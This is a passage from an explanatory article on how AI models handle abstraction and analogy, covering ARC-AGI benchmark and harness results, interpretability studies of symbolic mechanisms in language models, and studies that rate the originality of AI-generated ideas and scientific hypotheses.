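with a small bonus for beating the human figure. A model that finishes every level with twice as many actions as people therefore scores 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1 percent. Levels it does not finish count as zero.

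### From 3 percent to 100

ARC-AGI-1 was very hard for AI for its first five years. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20 percent of the private puzzles, and the best entry in 2024 solved about 54 percent. Shortly afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 88 percent on a similar set, using nearly $5,000 of computing per puzzle. Scores were much lower on ARC-AGI-2. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that o3 scored 3 percent. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24 percent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

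The foundation released the 2026 competition results on December 4. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who entered as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 percent. All the winning systems run offline.

Commercial models improved even faster on ARC-AGI-3. The table gives each model's percentage score on the hidden games, first with the foundation's standard harness and then, where available, with its provider's own software.

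| Model | When (2026) | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5 | |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring | 0.43 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8 | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | By December | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | By December | 81.2 | |

Opus 4.6 was the best model at launch. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all the scrambled-alphabet problems but scored only 0.2 percent on this benchmark, so being able to apply a known kind of rule to a new alphabet was little help in discovering the rules of a game.

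Some of the progress on the older puzzles may come from training on puzzles like them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could do this without seeing the private set. A model invents new puzzles, solves them, checks the answers and then trains on the successful reasoning, repeating this millions of times if necessary. The foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and 2, deliberately or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think with bare numbers, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's colour code even though the prompt didn't include it.

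The 2026 competition offers another sign that specialised training can raise scores substantially. Faisal mentions a model, very small by current standards, with 76 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). It was trained from scratch and scored 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. That is more than ten times o3's score, though on a different set of puzzles, and it doesn't mean the model is more intelligent than o3 in general.

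ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because its designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. A company could still train a model on its own games in the same format, and outsiders would struggle to detect this.

### What the harness lets a model keep

Astra's two September scores came from the same model playing the same hidden games in different harnesses. The standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it writes in its replies but discards the private reasoning behind each reply. According to OpenAI's July description, it also drops the oldest moves once the history grows too long. The provider's harness keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next. When the history gets too long, it replaces the older material with a summary, a process called compaction.

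OpenAI argued that the standard setup, which discards a model's reasoning between moves, made its models look worse than they were. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its earlier moves but not its reasons for them, so it had to work out the game again at every move. On the public games, keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised its score from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, with about a sixth of the output. OpenAI uses both settings in its own products. People in the test centre could remember their thoughts between moves, so discarding the model's reasoning hardly makes for a like-for-like comparison.

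The foundation defends the standard harness by arguing that a generally intelligent system should cope with it. On this view, the model gets all the information it needs and can write down anything, so a poor score means that it failed to identify what was worth writing down. A common interface also makes it possible to compare companies.

The foundation also worried about harnesses that build in human insight. A harness from Duke University, whose designers had worked with three of the public games, raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a version of one game. On another game, the model scored zero with or without it. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, got Claude models to about 99 percent on the public games by having them write each game's rules as a program and test it against what happened. The foundation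 does not treat scores on public games as a measure of progress, because designers can study those games in advance.

That objection doesn't apply to general memory settings. In a reply reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet himself ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but accepted settings that were not developed for it and that any customer can use, provided testers report the settings and the cost. The foundation now publishes both scores.

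Constantin (2026) drew a harsher conclusion from the gap in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. She pointed out that with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7 percent in OpenAI's harness, far above its best result in the standard one. She also noted that a widely shared comparison between Astra's 99.9 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent was misleading because the two models had used different harnesses. The fair comparison is 62.7 percent against 7.8 percent.

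Constantin's title goes too far, though. GPT-5.6 Sol also had its reasoning preserved and its history summarised, but it scored only 38.3 percent on the easier public games. Since memory settings can't make a weak model nearly perfect, most of the improvement between July and September must have come from the model itself. The gap between Astra's two scores is mainly due to memory.

An odd result from Astra fits this reading. In the standard harness, Astra scored 35.2 percent with reasoning off but only 17.5 percent at low effort, possibly because with reasoning off it works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

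The gap therefore shows a fairly specific limit of the model. Astra could learn the rules of nearly every game, but it often failed to preserve what it had learned when it had to rely on its own notes. A deployed model may therefore learn an unfamiliar task well in one piece of software and badly in another. Preserving the model's reasoning works better than relying on notes, but it makes the system harder to inspect because outsiders can read only the notes.

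### How Astra played

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider's harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. The median covers only people who finished the level, which makes the comparison harder for Astra. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI even after AI could finish the games. It found instead that once a frontier model has understood how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do.

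The 99.9 percent run used its moves efficiently but cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The foundation paid its human players roughly $13 per attempt before bonuses.

Astra seems to have kept track of each game through notes in a compact shorthand it invented for that game. The notes recorded where things were, what each control did and which steps came next. In a game with coloured mechanisms that grow and shrink, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are colours and the other numbers are lengths. The foundation had seen other models do something similar, but less precisely.

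In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, it began with a program for finding routes. It then added programs for handling combat, predicting where the patrols would move, and comparing its predictions with what happened on the screen.

The smaller competition systems also learn by writing things down. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 percent on the ARC-AGI-3 public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about the rules by trying a few moves at a time. They record confirmed rules and rejected guesses in files that outlast the model's limited working memory. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games, so anything the model learned about a particular game was in its working memory or those files.

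This is quite different from recognising a stored example. But it does not settle whether a model forms the same rules a person would, and the best evidence on that question comes from simpler puzzles.

### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues measured how often models reach a correct grid through an unintended rule, as Claude Sonnet 4 did with the "middle" colour. They used ConceptARC, which has 480 fairly easy puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "above and below" or "same and different". They classified each rule from three 2025 reasoning models as the intended one, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or one that did not fit them. They compared these with rules that people had written in an earlier study.

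| | Correct answers (%) | Share of correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule (%) |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 19 |
| People | 73.0 | 7 |

On accuracy alone, o3 looks slightly better than people. But over a quarter of its correct answers came with a rule that missed the idea the puzzle was testing. Models tended to describe cells, rows and numerical values, while people wrote about shapes and objects.

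The human figure is less certain than it looks, because the researchers could not classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave with correct answers. The comparison is also uneven, because people saw coloured pictures while the models got numbers, which encourage sorting and counting. People given the same numbers might have taken similar shortcuts, but nobody has tested this. Beger and colleagues reply that others had used scores on these numerical grids to claim that models reason like humans, and that their own results undermine that claim regardless of how people would have handled the numbers.

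A model's stated rule may not reveal how it solved the puzzle. In more than 90 percent of the cases that the researchers checked, the answer followed from the rule. But when they ran 48 puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only about 55 percent of cases.

Accuracy could also understate how often a model found the rule. When o3 received the puzzles as images, it gave the right answer for only 29.2 percent of them but stated the intended rule for 40 percent. It often identified the rule but failed to draw the correct grid.

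In November 2026, Mondorf and colleagues addressed the problem of shortcuts with 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids instead of the usual few. A shortcut that happens to work on one grid will probably fail on some of the others. The most accurate of the open models they tested, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63 percent of individual grids right, but every model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles. The gap between these figures means that models often solved some grids in a puzzle but failed others with the same rule, either because they made mistakes applying it or because the rule they had inferred only partly matched the intended one. Qwen3.5-27B did best on finding the centre (83 percent) and worst on counting (33 percent).

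These models were modest in size and much less capable than Astra, so their results may not carry over to it. An interactive game also exposes some mistakes that a grid puzzle misses. A player with a wrong rule will eventually press a key and see something unexpected, whereas a correct grid earns full marks even if the solver reached it by luck. Still, a player can finish every level using a rule other than the one the designer intended, and the scores don't show which rule the player used.

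### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

Melanie Mitchell, who co-wrote the ConceptARC study, has turned this concern into general advice. In a 2025 NeurIPS lecture, which she summarised in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, she argued that AI researchers should borrow methods from psychologists who study babies and animals, since those subjects can't explain their thinking either. She published the advice as six principles in *AI Magazine* in 2026.

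Her cautionary tale is Clever Hans, a German horse who became famous in 1904 for answering questions by tapping a hoof. He seemed able to do arithmetic, tell the time and identify composers. People suspected a trick, but he could perform without his trainer, and an official inquiry decided that his abilities were real. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then varied the conditions and found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had learned to notice the slight change in people's expressions when he reached the right number of taps.

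Mitchell's first principle is to watch for our tendency to see human qualities in whatever behaves a little like us. The second, which she thinks may be the most important, is to be sceptical of any explanation, including one's own, and to design experiments that could reveal an alternative, as Pfungst did. The third is to vary the test items, as she and Lewis did with the alphabets. The fourth is to be curious about how a system gets its answers, not just its score.

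The ARC work follows some of this advice. Hidden games that differ from the public ones are a serious test of generalisation, and the foundation looked into mechanism by studying Astra's notes. There are fewer controls. An obvious one would be to change which number stands for which colour, since this leaves the rule unchanged. Beger and colleagues ran preliminary experiments on the encoding used in ARC-AGI-1 and 2 and found signs that models had come to rely too heavily on the standard numbers.

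Mitchell's comparison has its limits too. Hans could do no arithmetic when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Astra had no questioner to read, and there was little it could exploit in the hidden games except how they worked. A shortcut that succeeds on nearly every level of 55 unfamiliar games, in fewer moves than most people need, must capture much of what matters in them.

### What the games leave out

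In March 2026 the foundation still maintained that models reason well only in fields they know a lot about and where answers can be checked exactly. Six months later, Astra learned games that, as far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it had never seen. This is strong evidence that a 2026 model can discover new rules by experimenting and use them efficiently. Calling this pattern matching requires stretching the term to cover patterns as general as the rules themselves.

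However, the games are small, closed worlds. The same action in the same situation always has the same result, and every game has a goal its designers chose, even if the player has to find it. The player never has to decide which problem is worth solving, or notice that a problem has no clean solution. Mistakes show up quickly and do little harm, which is seldom true of mistakes in court cases or medical treatment.

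The benchmark is also designed to leave out leaps between distant fields. The games require only core knowledge, so a solver has no reason to look for a solution in economics or military history. The students who remembered the fortress story but never connected it with the tumour might have done very well on ARC. The foundation's next test, ARC-AGI-4, should come closer to testing the missing abilities. Faisal reports that it is due in early 2027 and will require solvers to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.

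## How models work out analogies internally, compared with people

A correct answer is not enough to tell how a model reached it. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, succeeded by accident with the "middle" colour. Researchers can also examine the computation in open models, whose internal numbers anyone can download.

### Reading activations and changing them

A language model represents each token of a text as a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Dozens of successive layers revise these vectors. Each layer contains components called attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The numbers the model computes for a particular text are called activations.

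In probing, researchers train a small separate program to predict something about the text from the model's activations alone, such as whether two stories have the same moral. If this probe succeeds on new texts, the activations contain the information, but the model may not be using it. Similarly, engine noise is a fair guide to a car's speed, but muffling the engine would not slow the car.

To find out which activations a model uses, researchers have to change some of them and see whether the answer changes as predicted. They can replace activations with those from another text (patching) or set them to zero (ablation). This gives stronger evidence than probing, because changing activations the model doesn't use would not affect the answer. Ablation can still mislead when other parts of the network compensate for the missing one.

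*When Models Know More Than They Say* (McGovern, Craig and colleagues, April 2026) illustrates the problem. It compared what probes could read from small versions of Llama, Meta's open model, with what the models answered when asked. One task was to find stories that illustrate the same proverb. For example, a story about a business owner who weeps over early hardships but feels better for them matches one about a village presenter whose setbacks make her stronger. The other task was to find phrases with parallel constructions in Augustine's Latin sermons. Scores run from 0 to 1 and are high when the right candidates rank near the top.

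| | Llama, probed | Llama, asked | GPT-5.2, asked | Claude Opus 4.5, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same proverb | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Parallel phrases | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

McGovern and colleagues concluded from the sermons that Llama encodes knowledge it fails to use. But parallel phrases tend to be close together, and a program given only the distance between phrases scored 0.98, so the probe may also have been detecting position. The researchers shuffled the candidates to remove that clue when they questioned the models directly, so the two Llama scores are not really comparable. The proverb task is a better test of analogy, and there the probe did no better than the model's own answers.

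### How a model completes A-B-A

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, relied mainly on interventions. Their team included Taylor Webb, whose study of GPT-3 had started the argument about letter strings. They gave models puzzles made from random tokens, such as these:

```
iac    ilege  iac
ptest  yi     ptest
ks     ixe    ?
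```

In an A-B-A puzzle, the last item in each row repeats the first, so a row that starts with "ks ixe" ends with "ks". In an A-B-B puzzle, the last item repeats the second, so the answer would be "ixe". Since the tokens are arbitrary, a model can't get the answer from knowing which ones usually occur together. Llama 3.1 70B got 95 percent of these puzzles right after two examples.

Yang and colleagues found three kinds of attention head at work, in this order:

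1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in the early layers, turn items into variables. At the second "iac", they find the match with the first item in the row and record the role that this gives the token, which we can call A. In an A-B-B row, the match would be with the second item and the role would be B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in the middle layers, continue the pattern. At the end of the puzzle, they draw on the last item of each completed row. Both have the role A, so the heads predict that A comes next.
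3. **Retrieval heads**, in the later layers, turn the variable back into an item. They look up which token has the role A in the unfinished row, and find "ks".

The main test used pairs of puzzles in which the same token had different roles. In "iac ilege iac", the last "iac" has role A, but in "ilege iac iac" it has role B. The researchers copied the activations at that position from an A-B-B puzzle into an A-B-A puzzle. The model's prediction shifted from "ks" towards "ixe", as expected if the activations represented the role. If they had represented only the token "iac", the prediction should not have changed.

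Ablation supported the patching results. When Yang and colleagues removed the heads that had mattered most in patching, the probability of the right answer soon fell to zero. They had to remove nearly all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same effect.

The researchers repeated the patching tests on 12 more open models. All the Llama, Gemma and Qwen models had the three kinds of head and solved nearly every puzzle after ten examples. The four versions of GPT-2, a much older model, did poorly and showed no robust sign of symbol abstraction heads. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Compositional Circuit* also traced the three stages in three model families. Patching in activations from prompts with a different number of examples raised accuracy on one-example puzzles from 17 to 88 percent. Patches from the induction stage worked even between puzzles that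 had no tokens in common, which is hard to explain if the model is only matching familiar words.

The variables were not perfectly abstract, since the outputs of the abstraction and induction heads still carried traces of the particular tokens. But when Yang and colleagues trained a probe to tell A-B-A from A-B-B on one set of tokens, it was more than 98 percent accurate on entirely different ones, so part of each output represented the rule in the same way regardless of the tokens.

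A-B-A is also a very simple analogy, because its only relation is sameness and the source is in the prompt. Yang and colleagues found the same three stages in letter-string problems and in verbal analogies based on synonyms and opposites, but the verbal analogies relied on partly different heads. The models therefore seem to share a strategy across tasks without using the same set of heads for every analogy. Nobody has traced how a model would get from the tumour problem to the fortress story.

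### The same relation in a different format

If a model represents "opposite" abstractly, it should use the same representation whether the question is open-ended, multiple choice or in French. *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) tested this in two Llama and two Qwen models, using seven relations, including opposites, causes and plurals.

Researchers compared two ways of extracting a relation from a model. For a function vector, they use patching to find the attention heads that most affect the answer, then add up those heads' outputs. For a concept vector, they choose the heads whose outputs are most alike when the relation is the same, whatever the format. The top five heads from the two methods did not overlap in any of the four models. Many shared heads would have been expected if the models answered using their most abstract representation.

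Function vectors for the same relation were also almost unrelated when one came from open-ended questions and the other from multiple choice. To test the practical effect, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". Without intervention, the model gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" 2 percent. They then added a vector for "opposite" to the model's activations. The table shows which continuations gained the most probability, in percentage points.

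| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31), "dou" (+27) | "sweet" (+54) |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The fragments "su" and "dou" look like the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for sweet, and a multiple-choice answer begins with the bracket. So the function vectors encoded the format as well as the relation, while the concept vectors encoded little of the format.

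The concept vectors could strengthen a relation already in the prompt, but did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of it. The models therefore had a fairly abstract representation of "opposite" but used mainly other parts of the network to produce the answer. Opiełka and colleagues don't know whether the concept heads detect the relation, which the function heads then carry out, or are just a backup.

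This qualifies the A-B-A result. In Llama 3.1 70B, Yang and colleagues found that the symbolic induction heads are essentially the heads that produce function vectors. A mechanism can therefore generalize across the tokens that fill a pattern and still depend on how the question is laid out. GPT-4's results on the digit matrices were similar, as it handled new symbols but did worse when the blank moved. Nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it failed for this reason.

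### How training can produce symbols

These models develop variables like A and B without being programmed with them. To find out what produces these variables, Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained small networks from scratch on A-B-A and A-B-B puzzles. They then swapped the activations for the two roles and counted how often the answer flipped to the one the other rule would give. A high flip rate means the network relies on an abstract role.

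The flip rate depended mostly on the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, it was zero when the network first became accurate, and with 500 or more tokens, it was close to 100 percent. With 100 tokens, it was 5 percent for networks trained on two rules and 95 percent for those trained on ten.

Li and Webb also made some tokens appear only as A during training and others only as B, so a network could succeed by learning each token's role. Networks trained entirely on such tokens did almost perfectly on new puzzles of the same kind. But when they reversed the roles, the networks with a small vocabulary failed. This is pattern matching in the sense that critics of language models mean, and an ordinary test would not have revealed it.

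Some networks with small vocabularies first solved the ordinary puzzles with a statistical shortcut that also worked on new examples. When Li and Webb kept training these networks long after their accuracy had levelled off, the flip rate rose sharply. The networks had switched from the shortcut to something much more like a rule, although their scores had changed little.

Network design mattered much less, and even networks with no attention heads reached high flip rates. But these were small networks doing artificial tasks, and they reproduced only the abstraction stage of the mechanism in large models, applying the rule to the new row differently. Li and Webb did not test large models for the same effect, but their results make it plausible that the variety of text in pre-training pushes language models towards abstract variables.

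The linguist Tom McCoy has a broader account of how symbols can exist in a network made of numbers. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, start from a puzzle. If a network represented a sentence by adding up the vectors for its words, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would come out the same. It needs some way to record which word has which role. Their hypothesis is that networks learn to combine each item, called a filler, with a vector for its role, roughly according to this formula:

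E = W(f₁⊗r₁ + f₂⊗r₂ + …) + b

Each f is a filler and each r is its role. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other. W stretches and rotates the result and b shifts it, so the structure is not obvious from the numbers in E.

The formula preserves order. For example, if we leave out W and b and set A = 1, C = 3, the role "first" = (1, 0) and the role "second" = (0, 1), then CA becomes 3×(1, 0) + 1×(0, 1) = (3, 1), and AC becomes (1, 3). Without the roles, both would add up to 4.

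McCoy and colleagues trained networks to copy, reverse or interleave lists of letters. They then replaced the part of each network that encodes the list with a formula of this kind, fitted to imitate it. For every task and type of network, the rest of the network still gave the right output at least 97 percent of the time on average. A formula that ignored position failed on these tasks, but it worked well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter.

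The formula also closely matched activations in seven open language models. In one intervention, the researchers changed the role of "clever" in a model's representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", and the model then behaved as if the input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The formula even worked for sentences with "scientist" as the subject when the researchers had fitted it only to sentences where "scientist" had other roles. Analogy needs this flexibility. Mapping the solar system onto the atom, for example, means keeping a relation while changing the things it relates.

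According to Newsroom America's *Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans* (2026), McCoy compares a neural network to a pointillist painting, which is only dots up close but shows patterns from further away. On this view, a network can be just statistics and also use symbols.

The formula describes the representations a network ends up with, not how it computes them. The researchers also had to propose the possible roles themselves, and they tested whether models represent structure, which is necessary for mapping one situation onto another but distinct from it.

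### People and models misled by the same word

People who complain that AI "only" matches patterns assume that humans do something better. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, tested this assumption with short everyday scenes. In one, soup is on the stove, Ali turns on the stove, and the question is whether the soup gets warmer or colder. Nearly everyone says warmer. If the soup is on the table instead, it should get colder, but people often still say warmer, and so do language models.

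The researchers gave such questions to 142 people and 46 models, 42 of them open and four available only through an online service. People averaged 71 percent. Google's Gemma 4 12B, the model whose answers most resembled people's, got 61 percent. Its results correlated at 0.89 with human accuracy across 22 kinds of question, so it mostly did worse on the same kinds that people did.

Irrelevant details changed people's answers a great deal. When asked about coffee on the table, 79 percent of people correctly said it would keep getting colder if someone turned on the stove, but fewer than 1 percent said the same about stew. When Studdiford and Lupyan asked a second group some questions twice, people tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness does not fully explain such errors.

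Some of these mistakes may be reasonable readings, however. Someone who turns on a stove with a cold stew nearby is probably about to heat the stew, and people use a stove to heat stew more often than to heat coffee. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that the scenes are somewhat ambiguous. But a reader who fills in the usual story is still relying on familiar content rather than on the stated relations, which is the researchers' point.

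They also looked for the source of the resemblance inside the models. They changed either a word that affects the answer, such as "north" to "south", or one that doesn't, such as "painting" to "mountain", and used patching to see which attention heads responded to each kind of change. The models had heads of both kinds. When the researchers removed the heads sensitive to irrelevant content, the models' answers became much less like people's. Removing the heads sensitive to the abstract relation had less effect than removing heads at random. This pattern held across the 15 models they analysed this way.

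This is good evidence that pattern matching makes these models resemble people. It is weaker evidence about people, because two systems can make the same errors for different reasons and nobody can patch a human brain in the same way. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* argues that language models imitate human abilities through completely different mechanisms, as an aeroplane flies differently from a bird. But the paper assesses GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o against psychological theories and doesn't examine their activations, so it can't rule out shared mechanisms.

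These results contradict the simple view that people abstract and machines match patterns. People can reason abstractly, and they often notice such an error when they stop to think. But they don't reason abstractly reliably, even in simple scenes, and they make errors very similar to many of those that critics cite against AI.

### Can the findings carry over to the strongest models?

Abstraction and pattern matching can coexist in a network, and probably in a person. A model can learn variables from statistical patterns and use them when only the tokens change, but still make mistakes when the format is new or the scene is familiar. Asking which changes a particular system can handle is more useful than asking whether it abstracts or matches patterns.

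There is little evidence about how the strongest models work internally. The largest model in the patching experiments had 72 billion parameters, and outsiders cannot inspect the activations of GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. The strongest models probably have some form of symbolic mechanisms, since Yang and colleagues found them in every capable model they examined, and only the weakest lacked them.

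The weaknesses are less likely to carry over unchanged to stronger models. On the proverb stories, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than twice as high as the small Llama models. On the everyday scenes, DeepSeek-R1 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 87 percent, well above people. Their answers resembled people's less because they avoided many of the mistakes people commonly make. Studdiford and Lupyan suspect that these models have learned to choose abstractions that suit the task, but they could not look inside the models to check.

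The patching experiments explain how a model gets from a short prompt to its next few tokens, but a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and in them it can write out a rule, test it and correct it. Even a complete account of how the model predicts each token would not explain why it used one analogy and dropped another. Its written reasoning might help, but Beger and colleagues found with the grid puzzles that the rule a model writes can change from one attempt to the next.

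## Studies that rate the originality of AI ideas

Psychologists who study creativity set tasks that, unlike ARC puzzles, have no right answer, and judge what people come up with. Participants aren't given a source for an analogy, so they have to make any leap unaided. Researchers now set the same tasks for language models.

The most popular test is the alternate uses task. People get a few minutes to think of as many original uses as they can for a common object, such as a brick or a fork (McAuliffe, 2026, in *Q&A*). According to *Good human thinking populates AI's semantic blind spots* (2026), people who do well on the task also tend to achieve more in the arts and sciences.

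### One original idea and many different ones

Human raters can give each use a mark for originality. Researchers also measure semantic distance, which needs no raters. A program turns each text into a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between texts a and b is

distance = 1 − (a·b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a·b is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. For example, with two numbers per vector, "brick" might be (1, 0), "build a wall" (4, 3) and "grind it into pigment" (3, 4). The distance from "brick" is then 1 − 4/5 = 0.2 for "build a wall" and 1 − 3/5 = 0.4 for "grind it into pigment", so the pigment counts as the more original use.

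"Crush it for face paint" might get almost the same vector as the pigment idea. It would then also score about 0.4, but would add little variety to the list. An idea can therefore be rated original for its distance from the object and still be much like everyone else's. Distance also doesn't measure whether an idea makes sense. The tumour is far from both the fortress and a trombone, but only the fortress makes a useful analogy.

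By 2023, chatbots were doing well on single ideas. Koivisto and Grassini (2023), in *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task*, compared 256 people with three chatbots. The chatbots did better on average, partly because people also wrote down some poor ideas, but the best human ideas matched or beat theirs. The replication *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* gave people more suitable instructions and more time. The AI average was still higher, but the AI systems' best ideas no longer scored significantly above people's. *Can AI Enhance its Creativity to Beat Humans?* (2024) found that instructions also helped a model, which suggested more original uses for objects when told to be creative. In a later comparison with 100,000 people, reported by The Debrief, some models scored above the human average, but all scored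 below the most creative people.

AI does less well on variety. In the 2024 study, raters preferred the AI's uses when judging them individually, but the human uses varied more as a group. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) describes a study in which people and models had nearly identical average scores, but people's ideas were more diverse. Someone who wants one decent idea may do as well with a model as with a colleague, but if many people ask a model, they may end up with similar ideas.

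### Hypotheses for other scientists' puzzles

Proposing scientific hypotheses is harder than thinking of uses for a brick because it requires expertise. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this task. The team, led by James Evans at the University of Chicago, collected 121,640 preprints (papers posted before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to extract each paper's hypotheses and, separately, its background and the puzzle it addressed. They discarded background texts that were too similar to the paper's hypotheses and gave the rest to 26 language models. For each paper, each model proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

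The team invited 112,101 authors to each judge five AI-generated hypotheses about their own puzzle. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 on its novelty, its feasibility, its probability of being true, and their willingness to pursue it. Of the 6,749 authors who took part, 5,259 supplied the 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Seven of the models were reasoning models, including o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1. The other 19, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, answered without extended reasoning. Those 19 tended to converge on similar hypotheses for the same paper, and models from different companies were as alike as models from the same one. The reasoning models covered a wider range, and Bao and colleagues found no significant difference in diversity between them and the human authors. All 26 models date from 2025 or earlier, but nothing in the study suggests that the reasoning models of 2026 would be narrower.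 However, the study again measured diversity by semantic distance, which, as the researchers acknowledge, does not separate the things a hypothesis is about from the relations it proposes. A model could score well by varying the topic while proposing the same kind of mechanism each time.

#### Predicting that nothing will happen

Human authors and AI models also differed in their use of substantive null hypotheses, which predict that an effect or relationship is absent, and reasoning did not remove this difference. One puzzle concerned how the mix of political content in people's social media feeds affects their feelings towards the opposing party. The human authors predicted that changing the mix for six months would make no difference, because party loyalties are too stable. GPT-4o predicted that more opposing content would warm people towards the other side. o3 predicted that it would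 warm weak partisans but have the opposite effect on strong ones.

Humans proposed at least one null hypothesis, a prediction of no effect, in 0.8 percent of papers, while nearly every model produced one in fewer than 0.4 percent. For example, when asked why studies disagree about whether gut bacteria shorten a fruit fly's life, Google's small Gemma 3 12B produced the hypothesis that the bacteria have no effect once diet is equal. But in about 91 percent of the cases where the human authors had predicted a null, none of the 26 models produced one.

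It is unclear how much of this gap comes from the models themselves. The authors had preliminary results and years of experience, which no background text can supply. The prompt also asked for "publishable" hypotheses, and journals publish few null results, although the authors presumably hoped to publish too. The gap remained when Bao and colleagues gave the models longer extracts and when they tested a system with web access. They also compared three models before and after training to follow instructions. Two proposed far fewer nulls afterwards and the third slightly more, so that stage of training does not fully explain the gap either.

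### What the raters prefer

The best single predictor of whether scientists would pursue an AI hypothesis was how closely it resembled their own, even after accounting for how they had rated its quality. When a scientist rated one hypothesis a point more probable than another, they were about 0.31 points more willing to pursue it, compared with 0.12 for a point of novelty. Senior scientists were less willing than junior ones to pursue AI hypotheses, though both groups rated their quality about the same.

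This is a serious problem for anyone looking for analogical leaps, because a connection between distant fields will probably look unlike anything the rater has proposed and may also seem improbable. If scientists decline to pursue it, they may have spotted a bad idea or passed over a good one. The novelty ratings are more useful, since scientists gave lower ratings to hypotheses that resembled their own. But a far-fetched hypothesis can also be novel, and nobody asked the raters whether an idea drew on another field.

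The scientists also knew that every hypothesis came from an AI, and they didn't rate any human hypotheses for comparison. Their scores therefore can't show whether AI ideas are better or worse than human ones.

Raters are not very consistent. Bao and colleagues checked reviews of 26,731 conference submissions and found that two independent reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better only 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had scientists rate the same research idea twice to see how their standards changed.

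Replacing human raters with AI judges makes the problem worse. When Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the hypotheses for novelty, it gave the AI ones an average of 6.7 and the human ones 4.4. Ai2's *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?* reports that small changes to a test's setup can produce very different verdicts. A proof checker can determine whether an AI's mathematical result is correct, but no similar program exists for hypotheses about fruit flies.

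### Working with a person or with GPT-4o

Most people use AI as a partner, so researchers at Penn State compared AI partners with human ones. They randomly assigned people to work with another person (68 pairs) or with GPT-4o (72 pairs). Partners took turns at the alternate uses task and at writing a short story, and the researchers varied who went first.

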